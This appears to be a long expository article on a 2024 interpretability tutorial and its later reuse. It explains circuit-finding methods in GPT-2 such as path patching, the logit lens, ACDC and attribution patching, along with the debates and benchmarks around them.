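Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible answer is any two-digit number above 32. They generated 10,000 such sentences from 120 nouns for things that have a duration, with start years between 1102 and 1798. They left out years that GPT-2 encodes as a single token, because the model would not normally split those in two.

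Their main metric was the total probability of the years after the start year minus the total probability of the other years:

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 per cent. The corrupted prompts had 01 as the last two digits of the start year. A component that normally raises the years after 32 then raises all the years after 01, including many wrong ones.

Plain activation patching can't show whether a component affects the logits directly or through later layers. In these studies, which number the layers from 0 to 11, changing the output of feed-forward network 10 also changes what layer 11 receives. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what travels along a chosen path, so the logits can receive the corrupted output of network 10 while layer 11 still receives the clean one. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*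 (2023) generalized the method into a way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located. Path patching needs more runs, since a model has far more paths than components, and Hanna and colleagues used only 490 sentences for their search.

They worked backwards from the logits. Feed-forward networks 8 to 11 had the largest direct effects, along with one attention head in layer 9. But a feed-forward network handles each token's vector separately, so another component had to bring the start year to the end of the sentence. They patched the paths that led through the four networks and found six more heads, in layers 5 to 8.

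To test this circuit of seven heads and four networks, they let the original sentences reach the output only along its paths and fed the rest of the model the 01 sentences. The score was 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of the full model's. When they corrupted only the circuit instead, the score dropped to −36.6 per cent, meaning the model gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones. These results are good evidence that the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on these sentences.

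It is less clear whether the circuit computes "greater than" in general. It accounted for most of GPT-2's performance on a prompt about price ranges. On a rising series of years, it recovered only 67.8 per cent of performance, or 90.3 per cent once Hanna and colleagues added another feed-forward network and two heads. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still used the circuit and wrongly favoured later years. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it relied on other components and repeated 32. Hanna and colleagues placed the mechanism between memorisation and real arithmetic, and acknowledged that the feed-forward networks might work as a lookup table.

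### Reading components with the logit lens

Patching shows which components matter but not what they contribute. The final programme from Mohebbi and colleagues listed one technique for finding that out, the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebrist described in 2020. It multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix $W_U$, as if the vector were already the final one. Using it on the residual stream gives an early version of the prediction, and using it on one component's output shows which words that component makes more or less likely.

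Hanna and colleagues found that the heads in their circuit strongly raised the score of the start year, so they appear to copy it to the end of the sentence. Networks 9 and 10 raised the scores of the years after it, and network 11 raised those of roughly the next fifty. None of network 10's 3,072 neurons computed "greater than" alone, because a neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of scores up or down, and the right pattern depends on the start year. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of "greater than".

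The logit lens only measures a component's direct effect on the logits, so it can miss what the component does through others. For example, corrupting network 8's effect on later networks lowered performance by 39 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for its direct effect on the logits. Under the logit lens, network 8 raised the start year but did not favour later years, which alone would suggest that it has little to do with the comparison.

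It also skips the rescaling step that comes before the output matrix. Hanna and colleagues checked this by repeating the neuron analysis with path patching, which includes that step. The results differed in size but not in pattern.

In their abstract, Mohebbi and colleagues also promised to cover concept erasure and "(potentially)" polysemanticity and superposition, but the final programme mentions none of them. *Amnesic Probing* uses concept erasure as a test, and the greater-than study shows why it is useful. In that study, the vectors entering the feed-forward networks fell neatly in order of start year when plotted in two dimensions, but this ordering cannot fully explain how the model compares numbers. When Hanna and colleagues erased everything that a linear classifier could learn about the start year from the heads' outputs, the score dropped only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent.

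### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the sentences about Mary and John has 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others pass this information to the last position, where a third group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit alone reached 87 per cent of that.

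A circuit can get a high score like this and still be missing heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had not been copying the name started to do so. They therefore also tested whether the circuit was complete, meaning that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. That held for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for the worst case found sets where the two results differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the entire effect.

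Wang and colleagues used the circuit to find a way to mislead the model. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name should make it answer wrongly. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23 per cent. They conceded that someone could have thought of this without the circuit.

### Automating the search

Both studies took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph $G$ and goes from the output back to the input. At each edge it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how much further the output moves from that of the full model. It deletes the edge for good if

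$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $H$ is the current subgraph, $H_{\text{new}}$ is the subgraph without that edge, $D_{KL}$ is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68, and these edges covered all five types of component in their circuit. The algorithm saves the researcher's time, but it still tests the edges one by one. It also tends to miss heads that lower the score of the right answer, and its results depend heavily on the metric and the kind of corruption. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, it did perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, which had given Wang and colleagues noisy results, but poorly when it used activations from other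 inputs.

Attribution patching avoids most of the computation by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. If $e$ is the activation on an edge and $L$ is the metric, then

$$L(\text{patched}) - L(\text{clean}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

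This method scores every edge at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores. On two of three tasks, the results matched the circuits people had found by hand more closely than ACDC's did.

The estimates themselves were poor, explaining only 27 per cent of the variance in the true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The formula extends a straight line from the clean activation, so it overestimates effects that level off. It fails entirely if the metric is the distance from the clean output, because that distance is smallest at the clean activation and the gradient there is zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two further ways the method can make important components look unimportant, and adjusted it to correct for them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026)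 proposes a second-order correction.

The tutorial's reading list marked another variant, EAP-IG, as "coming soon". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al., 2024) introduced it the same month. Following Integrated Gradients, a general-purpose method, EAP-IG averages gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs instead of using one gradient at the clean input. With five points, it is five times slower than the method of Syed and colleagues, but still fast. With two points it found an unfaithful circuit for greater-than, but with three or more the circuits were consistently faithful. Its scores still did not match the true patching effects, so a method can apparently find the right edges without estimating their effects well.

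*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares such methods directly, and its results support the attribution methods. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove edges so that each search doesn't have to start from scratch. One trained agent found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours and then for others it had not seen in training.

### Can patching mislead?

The reading list included both sides of a dispute about a finer kind of patching, which replaces only one direction within an activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argued that this method can make a component seem to carry information that the model doesn't use.

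Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. An input of $x$ produces three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we run the network on 1 and patch in the run on 5 along the direction halfway between the first two values, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, although the signal normally travels through the third value. It uses the difference in the first value, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which is normally zero.

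Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in feed-forward network 8 to carry the position of the names in the indirect-object task, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that network. Their score is 0 per cent when a patch changes nothing and 100 per cent when it wipes out the model's average preference for the right name:

| What Makelov and colleagues patched | Score | Predictions flipped |
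|---|---|---|
| All of feed-forward network 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One trained direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction had a large effect, even though patching the whole network had none. Removing the part of that direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect.

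Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended the training method, which several of them had helped to develop. They applied the same test to the third hidden value in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier of the signal, and found that it failed too. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output leaves only a fifth of the effect, and the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues prefer to describe such cases as examples of how networks spread information over many neurons.

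The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the 46.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues note that the patch flipped only 4.2 per cent of predictions, which they take as a failure to find anything. A fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50 per cent without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so three with this much influence would reliably change the prediction.

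The reply shows that the test is not a sound definition of an illusion, but a direction that has an effect when the whole component has none still needs more evidence to support it. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits are less vulnerable to this problem because both searches patched the outputs of whole components. However, giving each head in the indirect-object circuit its own job may be too simple. Wu and colleagues found that no single head in layer 8 carried the position of the names by itself, and that the two most important heads together changed fewer than 20 per cent of predictions as expected.

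### Circuits built from features

Heads and neurons may be the wrong units. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). The original 2020 definition of a circuit used features as nodes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was coarser.

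Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) returned to features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Researchers usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions chosen out of a large learned set. Marks and colleagues built circuits from such features. When they removed the features that a person had judged irrelevant to a classifier's task, the classifier generalised better. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses a related tool that imitates what a feed-forward network computes.

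The evidence since then is mixed. *MIB* casts doubt on how well sparse autoencoders pick out variables that researchers already know a model uses. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits are already sparse when described using ordinary neurons, which would weaken the case for learning new units.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, also studies the greater-than task, so its results can be compared directly with those of the earlier study. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, on GPT-2 small. They selected influential features using one prompt, about a war that began in 1711, and tested them on about a hundred start years. Some features favoured late years, much as in the earlier study. More surprisingly, one feature promoted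 even years when the start year was odd, and another promoted multiples of five. One affected the prediction only for start years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11.

Goodfire compares the narrowest features to special-case lookups, which fits the possibility that Hanna and colleagues left open. But as Goodfire also suggests, choosing features from a prompt about 1711 will turn up features specific to 11. The transcoders had a token accuracy of only 59 per cent, so some of the narrowness may come from them rather than from GPT-2.

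## How the materials were reused and received

Besides the six-page abstract, Mohebbi and colleagues released a reading list with a part for each of the three lectures, and put their slides and notebooks in a public GitHub repository. In her own slides, Wiegreffe linked to a Zoom recording of the session. The abstract and the tutorial's website were online in July 2026. Mohebbi and colleagues last edited the website on 19 March 2024, two days before the tutorial, so it still lists the event as upcoming and doesn't mention the recording.

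The reading list has nearly 70 entries, with 23 on model-agnostic methods, 17 on context mixing and 28 on circuits and related work. It mostly covers research on text, with only one paper on speech and none on music, although Mohebbi and colleagues had promised results from both in their abstract. The entry for a blog post by Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, mistakenly links to the later paper by Syed and colleagues.

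There seem to be no published attendance figures, participant feedback or reviews, so the evidence of the tutorial's reception comes from later teaching and citations.

### The NAACL tutorial

The clearest reuse by someone outside the group came three months later, in June 2024, at NAACL, the conference of the Association's North American chapter. Wiegreffe taught the part of *Explanation in the Era of LLMs* on transformer internals. She pointed her audience to the Malta website, slides and recording, and credited Hanna for the slide that introduced circuits, with a link to the slides for the third Malta lecture.

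Most of the material she had in common with the Malta tutorial came from that lecture: activation patching, path patching, the residual stream and the logit lens. She left out the context-mixing measures and taught sparse autoencoders and two further methods instead.

One of these was causal abstraction, which tests a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses. The researcher represents the hypothesis as a small graph. If the task is to decide whether a number lies between two others, the graph might have one node for each comparison and a third that combines them. The researcher then changes the value of a node and makes the matching change to the network's vectors. If the graph and the network give the same answers after many such changes, the graph is a good description of the network. Wiegreffe warned that finding the right graph is very hard in practice.

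The other was to have one language model explain the neurons of another. GPT-4, a model from 2023, read texts marked with the activations of a GPT-2 neuron and proposed a description of what the neuron responds to. It then predicted the activations from the description alone. The description's score measured how closely these predictions matched the real activations. A later study of 300 of the top-scoring descriptions found an F1 score of only about 0.6, on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Wiegreffe concluded that language models can help summarise what a set of texts has in common, but their descriptions of neurons were not accurate enough.

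She also described the drawbacks of activation patching. Every patch needs its own run, and the method generally requires two copies of the model in memory. It also treats components as independent, because there are far too many combinations to patch them all. GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and feed-forward networks can be combined in about $10^{47}$ ways.

### Four weaknesses and an awkward advantage

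At the end of her session, Wiegreffe listed four weaknesses of looking inside transformers. People may never be able to understand high-dimensional spaces. They may believe they understand a model when they do not. Negative results can be uninformative. The field also had no standard evaluations or benchmarks.

The illusion of understanding is easiest to see with single neurons. A researcher who looks at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly might conclude that it detects song titles. With texts from another collection, the researcher might conclude that the same neuron detects historical events. People prefer simple concepts, so they tend to settle on the first one that fits.

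Wiegreffe's example of uninformative negative results is the logit lens. If the lens turns an intermediate vector into nonsense, the vector may still hold information in directions that the output matrix does not use. She thought the lens was mostly useful in later layers. She also doubted some positive results, asking whether a list of related words only shows that the output matrix is well organised. One variant, the tuned lens, replaces the output matrix with a matrix trained separately for each layer.

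Wiegreffe and Hanna have since helped address the lack of benchmarks by working on *MIB*, the 2025 benchmark for circuit methods. The other three weaknesses are harder to fix, and they apply to the methods taught at the Malta tutorial as much as to hers.

Wiegreffe listed as an advantage that many of these methods extend to other types of models. This is useful, but it makes the label "transformer-specific" less apt. Activation patching requires only a network whose internal activations one can store and replace, and most neural networks qualify. If probing counts as model-agnostic, then patching does too. The transformer-specific parts are the choice of what to patch, such as an attention head, and the use of the residual stream to separate one component's contribution from the rest.

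### Context mixing in videos and speech

InDeep, the presenters' own project, produced a series of six videos for engineers and policy makers, in an order that closely follows the three lectures. Zuidema introduces the field, and Jumelet explains why general-purpose methods may give unreliable findings. Alishahi and Mohebbi then cover context mixing, in one video each. Sandro Pezzelle of the University of Amsterdam, the only one of the six who did not teach in Malta, explains what a circuit is, and Hanna shows how to find one. The series page is undated and doesn't mention the tutorial, but the two are clearly related, since they share five presenters and the same order of topics.

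Jumelet's video also draws on cognitive science, which the Malta programme did not cover separately. The series has no equivalent of the notebook sessions.

Mohebbi lectured on context mixing again on 17 August 2025 in Rotterdam, at a three-hour tutorial for speech researchers. The programme in Interspeech's *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* (2025) gives his lecture almost the same outline as in Malta: patterns of attention, the limits of raw attention weights, and measures that go beyond them. It lists fewer measures: only attention weights, the norm-based measure and Value Zeroing. It omits attention rollout, an earlier method by Zuidema, who was one of the tutorial's organisers.

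In *Quantifying Context-Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi (2025) turned the study of French homophones into a notebook for the practical part, which measures mixing between whole words. The programme links to all the slides and notebooks.

The rest of the afternoon was quite different from the Malta tutorial. Probing and similar techniques took up 50 minutes, twice as long as Mohebbi's lecture. Besides training probes, participants learned to compare the vectors of different models using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two models agree on which recordings are similar. Gaofei Shen then lectured on feature attribution with gradients and with changes to the input. *Explaining Speech Classification Models with Feature Attribution* (Shen, 2025) provides a notebook on those methods, although Shen had led the study that found them unreliable on speech. The tutorial's references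 include that study.

In Malta, Mohebbi and Zuidema had announced a transition away from model-agnostic methods. The next year, they helped run a tutorial for speech researchers in which those methods filled more than half of the lectures and exercises. They do not appear to have changed their minds. Speech researchers had done less interpretability work than text researchers, so a first course for them had to begin with the basics. The group had not given up on attribution for text either. InDeep's *Tools and Tutorials* page promotes Inseq, a software library for feature attribution in models that generate text. Inseq has been downloaded more than 25,000 times.

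There was no session on circuits. The programme gives no reason, but one may be that suitable pairs of inputs are hard to make. In the greater-than study, the two versions of a sentence differed by one token and otherwise lined up exactly. Two recordings of similar sentences differ in timing throughout, so it is less clear which activation should replace which.

### From transformers to other architectures

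Zuidema also designed a broader tutorial with Ana Lucic of the University of Amsterdam, who had co-written the study of disagreement among attribution methods with Neely. The InDeep project's page lists no date or venue for it. It is probably the most recent of the three tutorials on the page, since it appears first, followed by the 2025 speech tutorial and then the Malta one.

The description begins with the main families of methods: feature attribution, concept-based explanations, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the mechanisms inside a model, including circuits). It then covers techniques for particular architectures, including transformers, graph neural networks (which process data made of linked items), diffusion models (which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step), and time-series models. It ends with uses in neuroscience, weather and climate research,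 and molecular simulation.

This keeps the idea that methods should fit the architecture but no longer gives the transformer special status. It also treats attribution as one of the foundations, though Zuidema and Lucic promised to emphasise recent work that goes beyond it. This position seems more defensible than the one in the Malta abstract, because the argument for using a model's internal structure applies equally well to a graph neural network.

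### Hanna's lectures in Amsterdam

Hanna gave two introductory lectures at the University of Amsterdam, one in 2024 and one in 2025. His slides reuse the Malta tutorial's third topic and the greater-than circuit, but do not mention the tutorial. Neither lecture covers the context-mixing measures.

The 2024 lecture makes a better case against relying on probes alone than the disagreement studies do, since none of those tested a probe. Hanna, in *Introduction to Interpretability in NLP*, asked how BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "The lawyers questioned the judge", a probe can detect that "lawyers" is plural from the vector for "lawyers", but also from the vectors for "questioned" and "judge", because attention has spread the information through the sentence. That might suggest that BERT keeps track of the subject's number at the object's position.

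Hanna described two experiments that test whether BERT uses information about singular and plural nouns when it fills in a missing verb. Both change BERT's vectors while it does the task. The first replaces the vector for "boys" in one sentence with the vector for "boy" from another. The second uses a linear probe, which draws a flat boundary between singular and plural vectors. Reflecting a plural noun's vector across that boundary makes the probe classify the noun as singular. If BERT then chooses the wrong verb, it was using that information.

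Both experiments produced errors where a linguist would expect them, and BERT did not use the grammatical number stored at the object. Context mixing had made the probe misleading. This supports the Malta presenters' warning about general-purpose methods. However, the remedy was to combine a probe with a causal test, and neither method is specific to transformers.

Hanna told students that the structure of his own circuit was faithful to the model, but that he and his colleagues had relied heavily on intuition to explain what its parts do and had not tested that explanation in the same way. He also pointed out that the contrast between the clean and corrupted inputs determines which circuit a researcher finds. His advice on the choice of replacement value was "Don't use zero ablations!"

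By 2025, Hanna had reorganised the material in *Introduction to Interpretability*, grouping patching with attribution and dividing attribution into three kinds, which trace a model's behaviour to its input, its training data or its components. Zhang, Lakkaraju and Adebayo used the same three branches in their 2025 NeurIPS tutorial. In this scheme, finding a circuit and finding the important words in a sentence are versions of the same task, whereas the Malta tutorial had contrasted them. Hanna still thought that scores for input words were often obvious and could not explain a mechanism. He also told students that component attribution has a mixed record as a guide to editing models.

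The main addition was a study of circuits built from features. It used sentences such as "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with a comma or with "was", depending on whether "the file" is the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, the study found 65 features that influenced this choice, and 155 for a second type of sentence. Some responded to single words, others to subjects or to the ends of clauses. Strengthening or weakening these features changed which continuation the model favored, while changing random features did not. The original dataset had only 24 sentences of each type, but the result held on a larger one. The researchers could not interpret some of the influential features, so this finer kind of circuit still left part of the mechanism unexplained.

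### Citations of the abstract

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) is at least one later survey that cites the Malta abstract. It describes a shift from model-agnostic to transformer-specific methods in words close to those of Mohebbi and colleagues, but it cites two works on interpreting neurons for the shift itself. It cites the Malta abstract in the next sentence, with two well-known papers on circuits, to support the point that methods aimed at attention heads, feed-forward networks and the residual stream allow precise interventions. The survey also credits shared software such as TransformerLens with contributing to the shift. None of this indicates that the tutorial caused the shift.

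The survey also counts probing among the core approaches to studying a model's mechanisms, whereas Mohebbi and colleagues had grouped it with the methods they questioned. Its methods chapter has sections on the logit lens, patching, sparse autoencoders, circuits and steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its residual stream), but none on context mixing.

In an extended example about "The keys are", the survey uses the methods in turn to check one claim. Behavioural tests show whether the model prefers the right verb, the logit lens shows at which layer the preference appears, and patching tests which components it depends on. Probes and autoencoders identify features that might encode grammatical number, and a circuit search tests whether those features work together. Hanna combined probes with interventions in a similar way in his lectures.

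The survey also acknowledges that methods specialised for transformers may not work on other architectures. State space models such as Mamba process text without the attention heads on which many of these methods rely, so researchers would have to check which ones still apply.
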